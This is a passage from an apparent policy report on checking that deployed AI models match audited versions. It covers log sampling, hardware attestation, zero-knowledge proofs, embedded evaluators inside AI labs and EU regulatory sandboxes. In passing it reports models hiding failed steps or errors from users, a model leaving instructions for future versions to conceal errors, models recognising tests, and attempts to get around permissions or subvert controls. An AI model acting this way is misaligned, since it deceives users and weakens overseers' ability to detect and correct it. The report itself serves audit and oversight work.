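3. The regulator then picks 300 entries at random.
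4. An evaluator runs those requests on the audited version of Tern, with the same seeds and settings, and compares the replies.

Suppose Calder secretly sends 1% of requests to a cheaper model. Each check has a 99% chance of picking an honest entry, so the probability of catching at least one diverted request is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

This holds whether Calder served a thousand requests that day or a billion, as long as the sample is random. But if Calder diverted only 0.1% of requests, the regulator would have a 26% chance of catching it with 300 checks, and would need about 3,000 to get back to 95%.

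The calculation also assumes that each check is reliable. If the comparison catches only half of the diverted replies, the chance of detecting any diversion falls from 95% to 78%. False alarms can be just as damaging, because if the comparison wrongly flags 1% of honest replies, an honest company would face at least one accusation in 95% of audits.

It is difficult to compare a service's replies reliably with those of a reference model because computers round numbers as they calculate. Adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, which occasionally changes a token (a word or word fragment) and then everything after it. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several services with random choices switched off, and none of the replies exactly matched those from their own copies of the models. *DiFR* (2025) addresses this by measuring how far a reply departs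 from the reference model, allowing for normal numerical noise. It reports detecting 4-bit compression within 300 tokens.

Missing log entries are a bigger problem than noise. If Calder leaves the diverted requests out of the log, the regulator won't find them, however many entries she checks. Customers can help by keeping their own records. The bank can pick some of its past conversations at random and look for them in the log, and the same sampling formula gives its chance of finding a gap. The regulator can also use Calder's compute records as a rougher check on the total number of requests.

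To re-run the model, the evaluator needs the logs, enough computing power and use of the audited weights, but doesn't need to inspect the weights. Re-running also exposes customers' conversations, so Calder would probably want the work done on its own premises.

### Attestation by secure hardware

A secure enclave on a chip, also called a trusted execution environment, can protect a model's weights while evaluators work on them. Through remote attestation, it can also prove which program it is running, even to someone who distrusts the computer's owner. The chip uses a secret key to sign a statement of which program it has loaded, and someone elsewhere can check the signature.

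Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed an audit around such hardware. For Tern it would work like this:

1. Calder and the auditor agree on a testing program. The chip loads it and signs a hash of it.
2. Both of them check the signature. Calder then sends its weights in encrypted form, and the auditor sends her test questions in the same way, so neither sees the other's secrets.
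3. The program runs the tests, and the chip signs a statement that links the score to hashes of the weights and the questions. The statement goes into a public log.
4. When Tern later serves customers, secure hardware checks its weights against the log and stops if they differ. Each reply comes with a signed statement linking it to the audited model.

A regulator could check these statements without access to the weights, but Calder would have to run its public service on suitable hardware and let outsiders inspect the program.

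Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype with a small Llama model of 8 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits per weight. It ran on ordinary processors and produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on a graphics chip (GPU). Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12. Most of the extra cost came from running without a GPU, while the secure environment itself roughly doubled the cost. The researchers expect a version that uses secure GPUs to cost as little as five times the normal amount.

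Cai and colleagues measured a much smaller slowdown when serving a model of the same size on one Nvidia H100 GPU. Secure mode cut output by 15% when the chip handled one request at a time, and by less than 3% when it handled 64 at once. This suggests speed will not be the main obstacle for models that fit on one chip.

The largest models run across many chips. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, describes current secure hardware as generally unsuitable for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes. It also warns that the hardware gives limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks. This matters if Calder, the provider, is the suspect, because it may have the chips in its own building. Everyone must also trust the chips' manufacturer.

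Companies have their own reasons to adopt the technology. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents it as a way to protect model weights and users' data. Google already uses hardware attestation in its Private AI Compute service, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of trust in a chip. Calder first publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint of Tern's weights. It then produces a file proving that the committed weights generate a given reply from a given prompt. Anyone can check the file, and it reveals nothing else about the weights.

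Checking is cheap because a random test can expose an error anywhere in a long calculation. Suppose Calder claims that multiplying two tables of numbers, A and B, gives a third table, C. If each table has 10,000 rows and columns, repeating the work takes about 10^12 multiplications. The checker can instead choose a random list of numbers, r, and test whether

A(Br) = Cr

Running a language model consists largely of multiplying tables of numbers, and a checker can test the result of each multiplication without redoing it. Suppose a developer claims that multiplying tables A and B, each with 10,000 rows and columns, gives table C. The checker picks a list of numbers r at random from a large range, multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares the answer with C times r. This takes about 3 × 10^8 multiplications, over 3,000 times fewer than multiplying A by B in the standard way.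 If even one entry in C is wrong, the two answers will almost certainly differ. Proof systems apply related tests to every step of the model's computation, in a form that lets the checker use a cryptographic commitment to the weights without seeing the weights themselves.

Producing the proof is the slow part. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds for zkLLM, a 2024 system, to prove one run of a model with 7 billion parameters. In November 2026 Anthropic and outside collaborators released FlashProve, a prototype for provable inference on MoE models (Help Net Security, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, 2026). Solberg's *Sable* (2026), from the same month, presented a system that handles longer conversations but does not hide the weights.

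| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model tested | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion active per token | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters |
| Proving speed on one GPU | About 110 tokens a second | About 44 tokens a second |
| GPU time compared with running the model | About 70 to 95 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of one proof | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
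| Time to check it | 17 to 21 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), Anthropic reports that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from Maverick. FlashProve would need about nine seconds.

Proving every reply would still multiply a provider's computing bill, but a regulator could ask for proofs of a random sample. Exame's *Anthropic cria sistema para verificar qual IA gerou uma resposta* (2026) explains that FlashProve generates its proofs after the reply is sent, which makes this sampling possible. One GPU would need about 47 minutes to generate proofs for 300 requests of 1,024 tokens each.

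Compatibility is a harder problem than cost. Both systems prove the output of a version of the model that uses only whole-number arithmetic, whereas providers normally serve models that use decimals. Liz Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies generated in the normal way matched the top choice of FlashProve's whole-number version at every position. Calder would have to serve a version of Tern built for the proofs, or accept a test that permits deviations and gives less assurance. FlashProve has an option to check every token, but its main benchmark checked only one per request.

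Solberg estimates that about 20,000 Sable proofs would leak a closed model's weights, so for now Sable suits models whose weights are already public. Song (2026) claims in *FlashProve-Next* to prove replies from unmodified commercial software. That would solve the compatibility problem, but the main demonstration took 450 seconds of GPU time on a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

Methods that need less computation give weaker guarantees. *Towards Verifiable AI* describes a method in which the provider commits to all the intermediate values of a run and then reveals a small random part of them. The commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds, but a checker who sees only a few values can miss an error elsewhere, and the proof reveals some of the weights.

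### Identity without safety

None of these checks shows that the audited model was safe. A valid proof would rule out the swapped answers that Goyal and colleagues probed for, but Tern's genuine answer could still help someone build a weapon. Tern could also have behaved well in the audit only because it recognised the test.

Ticong notes that customers must also get the commitment from a trusted party, because a provider could publish a commitment to a cheap model and call it Tern. The auditor could supply the commitment with her report. Even then, the proof covers only the calculation it describes, so it would not reveal a change to a filter or tool outside that calculation.

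### What regulators could require now

A regulator could already require hashes of the audited weights, prompts and filters, along with a dated list of every later change. The European Commission's evaluators could compute the hashes themselves under the Commission's existing access powers. Providers could keep the audited version available and tell users whenever a different model answers. These measures cost little and would catch most ordinary drift from the audited version.

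Random re-running is the most promising check against deliberate substitution of a large model, and it needs no new hardware. The regulator and Calder would first have to agree on how much numerical noise to allow and test the comparison on known copies and known substitutes. Output comparison is a useful supplement because a regulator can do it without warning, but it is too weak to rule out that a provider is serving a compressed copy.

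Hardware attestation is realistic today for a model that fits on one secure chip, but it still needs engineering work for the largest models. Zero-knowledge proofs are still at the research stage, and Exame notes that Anthropic does not maintain FlashProve's code. A rule requiring such proofs now would force providers to serve modified models limited to very short conversations.

Whichever check it uses, the regulator has to decide in advance which changes require a new audit. A day of repeated tests might be enough after rounding Tern's weights, but retraining it on new data might require a full evaluation. Without such a rule, Calder could admit that the hashes differ and still argue that the old audit applies.

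## Evaluators working inside the company

Calder might prove that its customers are using the audited version of Tern while its own engineers use a stronger, unfiltered version. Finding out whether anyone monitors the internal version requires examining how Calder operates. An embedded evaluator is an outsider who does this from inside the company, with access like an employee's to its models, staff and records over an extended period.

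### Claims about the company

Suppose Calder's safety framework contains these statements:

- "Our safeguards also apply when our own staff use Tern."
- "Only 12 employees can copy Tern's weights."
- "Our safety committee can stop a release."

Testing Tern would not confirm any of these claims. To check the safeguards, an evaluator would compare a list of every internal tool that runs on Tern with the list of tools that Calder monitors. To check who can access the weights, she would get the names from the storage system itself, because the written policy may omit a contractor whose account nobody closed. The committee's power is the hardest to check, because a committee that has never stopped a release may have had no reason to or may have been afraid to. She would look for a case in which the committee objected and find out what happened next.

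Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to draw conclusions about a whole company from a test of one part. They argue that risk comes from the interaction of digital systems, computing hardware and governance, and that a model can cause harm without reaching the public. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, found little evidence that outside assessments covered company-wide governance or compliance with companies' own safety frameworks.

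### Several months inside

Until recently, companies called in outside evaluators shortly before launch, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*. By then an evaluator can see how a model behaves, but not how it came to behave that way. John Steidley of Palisade Research argues that when a model does well on a test of whether it resists being shut down, outsiders need training data and evaluation logs to tell whether the developer trained it to pass that test.

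In Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the group describes a longer engagement. Six of its evaluators will work inside OpenAI for four months, looking for "subversion", meaning attempts by a model to defeat the controls on itself or its successors. They will assess four claims:

- training did not give models an incentive to subvert controls
- strong tests and red-teaming do not bring out subversion
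- models have not attempted it during internal use
- the reasoning behind it would be detectable

UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI will give Apollo relevant code and data, and training runs that include rewards and any available reasoning. Apollo can also query checkpoints, copies of a model saved during training.

With similar access at Calder, an evaluator might spend the first month on training records. Suppose she reads 500 attempts that earned Tern a high reward and finds 15 in which it hid a failed step. She then queries the checkpoints and finds the habit in week nine but not in week six, so she asks the engineers what they changed in between. OpenAI has found something similar in its own records. UA.News reports that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions telling future versions of itself to hide errors from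 users.

In later months she might turn to the work Tern does for Calder's staff. Suppose Calder's monitor has flagged 18 attempts to get around permissions. To estimate how many it missed, she plants 50 known examples in the logs, and the monitor flags 45 of them. If real attempts are as easy to detect as the planted ones, the monitor catches 90%, and 18 flags suggest about 20 attempts in total. Subtle attempts are probably harder to detect, so the true number could be higher.

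### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to express how much confidence an audit deserves. They range from a time-limited audit of one system to continuous verification that would remain reliable even if the company tried to deceive the auditor.

| Level | Access and method | Confidence it gives | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A time-limited audit that relies heavily on what the company provides | Mainly covers one system's properties | A starting point for leading AI companies generally |
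| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | Extends to risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced companies |
| AAL-3 | Examination of all relevant systems and processes | Depends on fewer untested assumptions | Research and early pilots |
| AAL-4 | Continuous verification designed to withstand deception | Can rule out deception large enough to matter | Research, with pilots after those for AAL-3 |

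Suppose Calder gives an auditor the logs of 40 internal projects and hides a 41st. At AAL-1, she might accept the logs as complete. With AAL-2 access, she might compare them with records of computing use and notice that some chips were busy on an undisclosed project. At AAL-4, she would have to show that no significant project was missing, which is much harder because she would also have to rule out false computing records.

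Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and say that AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. A regulator therefore cannot yet buy an audit that rules out serious deception. The levels are a proposal and have no legal force. Several contributors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which would be obvious candidates to carry out such audits, so they have relevant experience but also an interest in demand for deep audits.

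### The company's own auditors

A company can also employ people to check its controls. Internal auditors, which listed companies and banks routinely have, report to the board instead of to the managers whose work they examine. Commitment 8 of the Code of Practice requires signatories to make someone responsible for assuring the board that they manage systemic risk adequately. An internal audit team could do this, although Gomez and colleagues note that the Code lets companies arrange it differently.

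Gomez and colleagues compare audits of models, of the technical systems around them, and of governance. Model audits give the most direct evidence of dangerous abilities, but they need scarce specialists, can delay releases and go out of date quickly. The paper cites a gap of roughly 110 days between major model releases, so a yearly model audit would reach only about one release in three. Governance audits cost less and remain valid for longer, because companies seldom change who has the authority to stop a release. But a board with excellent procedures can approve a dangerous model if the test results it receives are wrong.

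Some see advantages in a mixed team led by a chief audit executive inside the company, who brings in outside specialists. The executive can then keep the most sensitive information among employees and share the rest. A fully outsourced team would be more independent but expose more secrets.

An internal auditor may stay for years and learn where to look, but the company employs her. The public does not normally see her reports, but the European Commission can request them. If Calder's auditor warned the board in March that nobody was monitoring an internal version of Tern, and that version attacked another company in June, her report could be important evidence that Calder was negligent. Calder's managers might therefore prefer her not to put such warnings in writing.

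### From pledges to pilots

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in embedded evaluators with employee-level access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, matched the pledge on 12 September. Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic was still working out what evaluators could see and how they would report their findings.

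OpenAI was apparently the first to reach detailed agreements. On 16 November it named four assessors in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Besides Apollo, they are:

- **METR**, which will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed
- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, which will assess the quality and coverage of OpenAI's internal alignment tests
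- **Goodfire**, a research lab that studies the internal workings of models, which will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers

These questions are useful but mostly concern models. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An assessor could finish its work without learning whether anyone at OpenAI can stop a release. Transluce and OpenAI plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would include information on how test results affect release decisions.

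On 27 November the AI Office called for participants in its January 2027 workshop on embedded evaluation. The European Commission wants advice on qualifications, access, the length of engagements and rights to publish. It also asks who should grade embedded evaluators, and how to count confidential work when judging their experience, since evaluators may not be allowed to show their most relevant work.

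### What evaluators asked for and what they got

In September the AI Evaluator Forum, which publishes standards for outside evaluation, set out minimum conditions for evaluators in a public letter that more than 200 researchers have signed. The conditions include broad access, independent control of findings and protection from retaliation. The Commission cites the letter and a white paper by the research organisation GovAI as examples of an approach based on employee-like access. Apollo wants access equal to an employee's, including data, logs and documentation that a developer might prefer to hide.

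| | What evaluators asked for | Apollo's pilot | Transluce's pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | As broad as an employee's | Material relevant to agreed claims, models and periods | Selected models, tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| Publication | Independent control of findings | Two reports with Apollo's own conclusions | Its own report, with no results on internal-only models |
| Redaction | No suppression of unfavourable evidence | OpenAI may request removal of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request removal of intellectual property and other non-public information |

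Transluce acknowledges in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It can ask for more during its six weeks, and OpenAI decides whether to agree. METR said in October that evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions, as quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). METR accepted a narrower assessment than it had proposed, as OpenAI admits in a footnote.

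Limits on talking to staff may matter as much as limits on access to files. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest others. If another employee approaches an Apollo evaluator, the evaluator must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

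Suppose 500 people at Calder work on Tern, and five of them know that managers overruled the safety committee. An evaluator who interviewed 60 people chosen at random would have about a 47% chance of meeting at least one of the five. If Calder chose the 60, it could reduce that chance to zero.

Even when evaluators are free to meet employees, the employees may be afraid to talk. OpenAI had recently fired three employees who worked on safety, including Tomek Korbak, its technical contact for two outside investigators. thezvi writes that the ostensible reason was improperly sharing information in an outside collaboration, and that the firings, justified or not, could discourage others. Korbak accuses OpenAI of quietly abandoning its September promise.

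OpenAI told Boise State Public Radio that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. These pilots do not provide the employee-like access that was pledged, although starting with a limited pilot is reasonable when the work involves unreleased models. Nightingale researchers think the limits could leave Apollo unable to reach a definitive finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

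### Control over what evaluators publish

Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in September that embedded evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But two unnamed people told Reuters that both companies were seeking strict editorial control as recently as 5 October. Another source said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

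Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, conclusions and publications. With new firms, it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports while they learn how its models work. If Anthropic treats Faculty, its first embedded evaluator, as a new firm, Faculty will have less freedom than those earlier evaluators. OpenAI said it does not seek approval over the full text of reports. It redacts confidential information, and evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

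Trade secrets and evidence of risk can be hard to separate. If an evaluator discovers that a particular reward taught Tern to hide its errors, readers need to know what the reward was to judge her conclusion, but that detail could also help a rival learn how Calder trains its models. A company with a veto could call almost any embarrassing detail confidential. Reuters saw a contract that bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

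Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects readers from office rumours, but it also lets OpenAI withhold confirmation of something true. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo is allowed to say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Apollo calls this permission "meta-transparency" and considers it essential.

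These disclosures help only if evaluators feel free to make them. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, investigated OpenAI's Hugging Face incident. They said they did not want to deter developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this concern influenced how they drafted and redacted their report.

### Who pays, who chooses and who may work for a rival

Transluce is avoiding the most obvious financial conflict of interest by taking no payment for its pilot, though OpenAI will cover computing costs and provide devices and workspace. Transluce still needs OpenAI's goodwill for the larger assessment planned for 2027, and the money to pay its staff has to come from elsewhere. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know they give something up in exchange for privileged access.

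If many AI companies jointly funded one inspection body, it could criticise Calder without losing most of its income. Koivula and Tlaie describe a similar arrangement in Germany, where more than 20 entrepreneurs responded to a fatal boiler explosion in 1865 by founding an association to inspect and insure boilers. It grew into the first of the TÜV inspection bodies. The AI companies would still share an interest in lenient inspections, so the body would need some outside supervision. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation and whose standards would need government approval.

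OpenAI chose its four assessors and must also approve the individual Transluce staff. It can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These checks are sensible for anyone who will handle unreleased models, but a company could also use them to exclude a known critic. Goodfire raises a different concern because it will mainly help OpenAI's researchers improve their models. thezvi relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. An evaluator whose founders hope to sell to the company it evaluates has a strong reason to please that company.

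Reuters reports that measures under discussion to keep evaluators from carrying secrets to competitors include having employees watch embedded teams at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. An observer might stop someone copying a file, but could also discourage employees from speaking openly. The ban would protect secrets but make evaluators scarcer and more dependent on one company. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods when people move between industry and auditing in either direction.

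### A few deep evaluations or many shallow ones

Apollo's pilot will take six people four months, or two person-years, to examine four claims at one company. Keeping a team of six at each of six companies all year would take 36 people for this subject alone. If each evaluator worked for four months and then had to wait six months before joining another company, filling those 36 posts would take 90 people. Qualified evaluators are already scarce, and AI companies want to hire them too.

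Companies can give shallower access to far more people. Suppose an embedded team has a 60% chance of finding a particular weakness in Tern, while each of ten outside teams has a 10% chance. If the outside teams work independently, the chance that at least one of them finds it is

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

The outside teams do slightly better in this example, and no single relationship with the company influences all of them. If they all try the same methods, though, their combined chance of finding the weakness could be close to 10%. And if the weakness exists only in a version that Calder's own staff use, ten teams testing the public product cannot find it.

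Broad access is better suited to finding failures in released models, where a variety of methods matters most. Companies should reserve scarce embedded evaluators for training, internal use and release decisions, which outsiders cannot see. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI making a similar distinction between sustained on-site work and evaluations of released models or public documents. Transluce says that embedded assessments cannot replace public transparency and other oversight.

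### What a regulator gains

If a regulator did not appoint an embedded evaluator, it cannot decide what questions she investigates or order her to continue when the company ends her contract. Her confidentiality agreement may also limit what she can volunteer. The regulator should not treat her report as its own evaluation, especially if the company chose both the evaluator and what she evaluated.

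The Commission can still use the evaluator's work to write better information requests, much as it would use a whistleblower's tip. If her published report mentions a separate log of Tern's internal use, the Commission can request that log by name. It can also request evidence that the public cannot see. For example, Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the Commission could ask OpenAI for that version.

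Regulators can also use a record of what a company refused to share with evaluators. Transluce plans to publish what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. If OpenAI declined to provide a set of training transcripts, the Commission could demand them itself.

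## Regulatory sandboxes as supervised trials

In a regulatory sandbox, a public authority follows one product for a limited time before it goes on sale, whereas an embedded evaluator studies how a company develops its models. The authority can stop the trial, but companies join voluntarily, usually because they want advice on how the law applies to something new.

### The rules at the end of 2026

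The AI Act originally required every EU country to have an AI sandbox running by 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus, moved the deadline to 2 August 2027. A country can run its own sandbox, share one with its neighbours, or join an existing one that gives its companies equivalent coverage.

The Omnibus as enacted also provides that the AI Office "may" open an EU-level sandbox, but it sets no date. The law firm CMS's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives a 2028 start date, but it describes the Commission's proposal. A company therefore cannot assume that an EU-level sandbox will open in 2028, or that one will open at all.

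Article 58 leaves the detailed rules to the Commission, which published a draft in December 2025. The Commission adopted the final version, Implementing Regulation 2026/2487, on 10 November 2026, according to Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026), a Norwegian page that tracks the regulation. The rules apply to every sandbox under the Act, including any that the AI Office opens.

### From application to exit report

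Suppose a start-up uses Tern to build a hospital assistant that reads a patient's notes and drafts the list of medicines for the discharge letter. A doctor then checks and signs the list. The start-up is unsure how much checking the law requires, so it applies to join its national sandbox.

The assistant must not be on the market yet, unless the start-up is changing it substantially. The authority then compares applications. The criteria in Europalov's text of the regulation include the legal or practical problem the company faces, how much the authority and the sector would learn, the public benefit, and the proposal's maturity and novelty. The European Commission's draft, *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025), gave the authority three months to decide. A rejected applicant can appeal.

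Small companies have priority and take part for free unless they cause exceptional costs. Larger companies may have to pay the authority's costs for their participation. A company from outside the EU must also appoint a representative who takes responsibility for it, according to newmoney's *ΕΕ*, a Greek press report on the final rules.

The start-up and the authority next agree a plan. The draft required it to cover at least:

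- the system and the company behind it
- the timeline, with an end date
- the objectives and the activities
- the legal requirements that the trial will examine
- any use of personal data
- safeguards, and a procedure for serious incidents where the authority considers one necessary

For the hospital assistant, the plan might set a six-month trial in two hospitals, with a pharmacist checking every letter before the hospital sends it. The plan's list of legal requirements matters most to later readers of the results. If the plan covers accuracy and human oversight but not cybersecurity, a successful trial is no evidence that the assistant can resist an attack.

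During the trial, the authority advises the start-up and helps it look for risks. The data protection authority takes part because the assistant reads patients' records. Under Article 57, the supervising authority can suspend the testing if it finds a significant risk that nobody can adequately reduce, and it must then inform the AI Office. newmoney reports that the final rules require authorities to suspend a project that poses serious and irreparable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights.

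At the end, the authority writes an exit report on the activities, the results and what the parties learned. If the company asks, the authority also provides written proof of the activities the company completed successfully. Both documents could be useful to other regulators, but according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, the Commission and the AI Board can read the exit report only if the company agrees, and it can be published only if both the company and the authority consent.

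Published reports may therefore give too favourable a picture. Suppose 12 of 20 trials go well and 8 go badly, and the companies agree to publish 11 of the good reports and 2 of the bad ones. Problems would appear in 15% of the published reports (2 of 13), although 40% of the trials went badly. Each authority must also send the AI Office an annual report covering incidents and lessons, and publish at least a summary. An official should compare the annual report with the published cases before drawing conclusions from those cases.

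### What a participant gains

The start-up's main benefit is advice from the authority that will help enforce the law. The authorities also cannot fine it for breaking the AI Act if it keeps to the plan and the terms of participation and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. The clause on fines names only "prospective providers", so a company that enters with a major change to a product it already sells might have to argue that it qualifies.

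Protection under other laws is narrower. The start-up avoids a data protection fine only if the data protection authority took an active part in the supervision and gave guidance on compliance. The start-up also remains liable for any damage, so a patient who has a stroke after the assistant omits a blood thinner can still sue.

Europalov's text states explicitly that leaving a sandbox is neither an approval to sell the system nor grounds to presume that it complies with the Act. Market regulators and notified bodies, the organisations that check certain products before sale, must take the exit report "positively into account" and use it to speed up their work to a reasonable extent. For example, a notified body could reuse the assistant's accuracy figures from the trial, but would still have to assess everything the trial plan left out.

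Public descriptions of sandboxes can obscure this limit. In *AI regulatory sandboxes*, Germany's federal network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, lists legal certainty among the aims of sandboxes and says that oversight by the authorities "ensures regulatory compliance". A hospital that read this might assume that an AI system had passed an inspection because it had completed a sandbox trial.

### What the hospital trial can measure

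The assistant suits a sandbox because it has a stated use, and the supervisor can measure how well it works for that use. Suppose the hospitals randomly assign 1,200 patients, half to the assistant and half to the usual process. The pharmacist finds that 18 of the assistant's 600 drafts contain a wrong or missing medicine. Doctors correct 12 of them and sign the other 6, so 1% of the signed letters contain an error. In the other group, doctors working alone sign 24 incorrect letters, or 4%. The difference is 3 percentage points with a standard error of about 0.9, which is strong evidence that the assistant reduced errors in these hospitals.

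The supervisor learns how often doctors notice Tern's mistakes, which no test of Tern alone could have revealed. But doctors may check more carefully while a regulator is watching, so the 1% could rise after the trial. The trial is also too small to measure very rare errors. If none of the 600 letters contained a potentially fatal mistake, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 0.5%, or 5 such mistakes in every 1,000 letters.

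For other evidence, the supervisor depends on Calder:

- whether Tern's training data contained patients' records
- what Calder's own safety tests found
- how Calder protects Tern's weights
- whether Calder changed Tern during the trial

The start-up can pass on the documentation that Calder gives its customers but cannot vouch for it. The national authority cannot order Calder to open Tern for inspection, because the Commission alone supervises general-purpose models. The authority can tell the start-up to get better evidence or use a different model, but this will work only if Calder values the start-up's business or a good alternative exists.

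### When the model changes after exit

Suppose that three months after the trial, Calder replaces Tern with a new version. The exit report still describes the old one, and Article 57 sets no expiry date for exit reports. The start-up could run the 600 sets of notes through the new version and have the pharmacist check the drafts. Suppose 8 of the 18 old errors disappear and 17 new ones appear, for a total of 27.

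The evidence against the new version is limited, even though it looks 50% worse. The versions differ on 25 letters, and if they were equally accurate, a split at least as uneven as 17 to 8 would occur about 11% of the time. The start-up would need more cases to settle the question, and a new trial to find out whether doctors catch the new errors, which may be harder to spot than the old ones.

A good sandbox plan would deal with this before the start-up leaves the sandbox. The start-up could commit to using a fixed version of Tern, repeating the tests before switching to a new one, and telling the regulator if errors exceed an agreed level. Calder would have to keep the old version available, which a small customer may not be able to demand. If the update changes the assistant substantially, the start-up could apply to re-enter the sandbox.

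### What a trial of one product leaves out

Even a perfect trial of the hospital assistant would cover only one use of Tern. Nobody applies to a sandbox to test whether Tern can help a criminal break into a network, although the Act's rules on systemic risk address that kind of danger.

Trials of single products can also hide the cause of a problem. In its March 2026 comments on the draft rules, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) recommended adding sandboxes for particular technologies to those for particular sectors. It gave the example of language models that invent facts or show bias, where a hospital sandbox may reveal "only the surface manifestation of a risk" and miss its structural causes. If Tern invents medicines in a hospital and court cases in a law firm, two sector sandboxes could each recommend a filter without anyone examining the training that caused both problems.

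According to Europalov, the final rules still mention sector sandboxes but not technology sandboxes. Nothing prevents an authority from admitting several products built on Tern and comparing their failures. It could then give the AI Office a specific reason to investigate the model.

### When one company makes the model and the system

The EU-level sandbox would narrow this gap for some products. It would admit systems that the AI Office supervises, mainly those built on a model developed by the same company or another in its group. It could also admit systems built into very large online platforms and search engines, whoever made the model.

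Calder's chat app could therefore enter the sandbox, and the Office could compare the trial results with Calder's technical documentation for Tern. If users got dangerous chemistry advice from the app in 2% of supervised attempts, the Office could ask Calder for its own tests of the same weakness. If Calder's answers were inadequate, the Office could use its separate powers to evaluate Tern. A national authority supervising the hospital start-up has none of these options.

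The trial would still concern the app. The sandbox does not automatically give the Office the right to examine the training data or an internal version of Tern, so the Office would need to use its other powers to do so. The plan should also specify which duties it covers. Otherwise Calder might argue that following advice about the app in good faith protects it from a fine over the model.

The EU-level sandbox excludes products covered by sector safety laws, such as medical devices, and certain systems used in policing, border control, finance and the courts. If the hospital assistant counted as a medical device, it could not enter that sandbox even if Calder had built it. It would have to use a national sandbox, where the medical device authority could take part.

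The Office must also give priority to small companies and to "small mid-caps", which are somewhat larger. This priority fits poorly with the sandbox's scope, because few small companies develop their own general-purpose models. Calder would wait behind them, and the products that reach the most people might be among the last to get a place.

### Spain and the other early sandboxes

Spain's sandbox is the furthest along in the EU. It opened in 2025 with 12 high-risk systems, the category for which the Act sets detailed safety requirements. Marcelin's *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a note for the European Parliament's think tank, reports that the Spanish authority AESIA used this experience to publish compliance guidelines in December 2025. The guidelines are good evidence that a regulator can turn a few trials into advice for companies that did not take part, but they don't show whether the 12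 systems became safer. That would require a record of the faults found in each system and whether its maker fixed them.

The EUSAIR pilot's tests exposed a weakness in one startup's chatbot, and the startup added safeguards, though this was a very small-scale result. Researchers from Luxembourg supplied the software that recorded the results. Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox puts more emphasis on testing and pairs companies with specialist testers.

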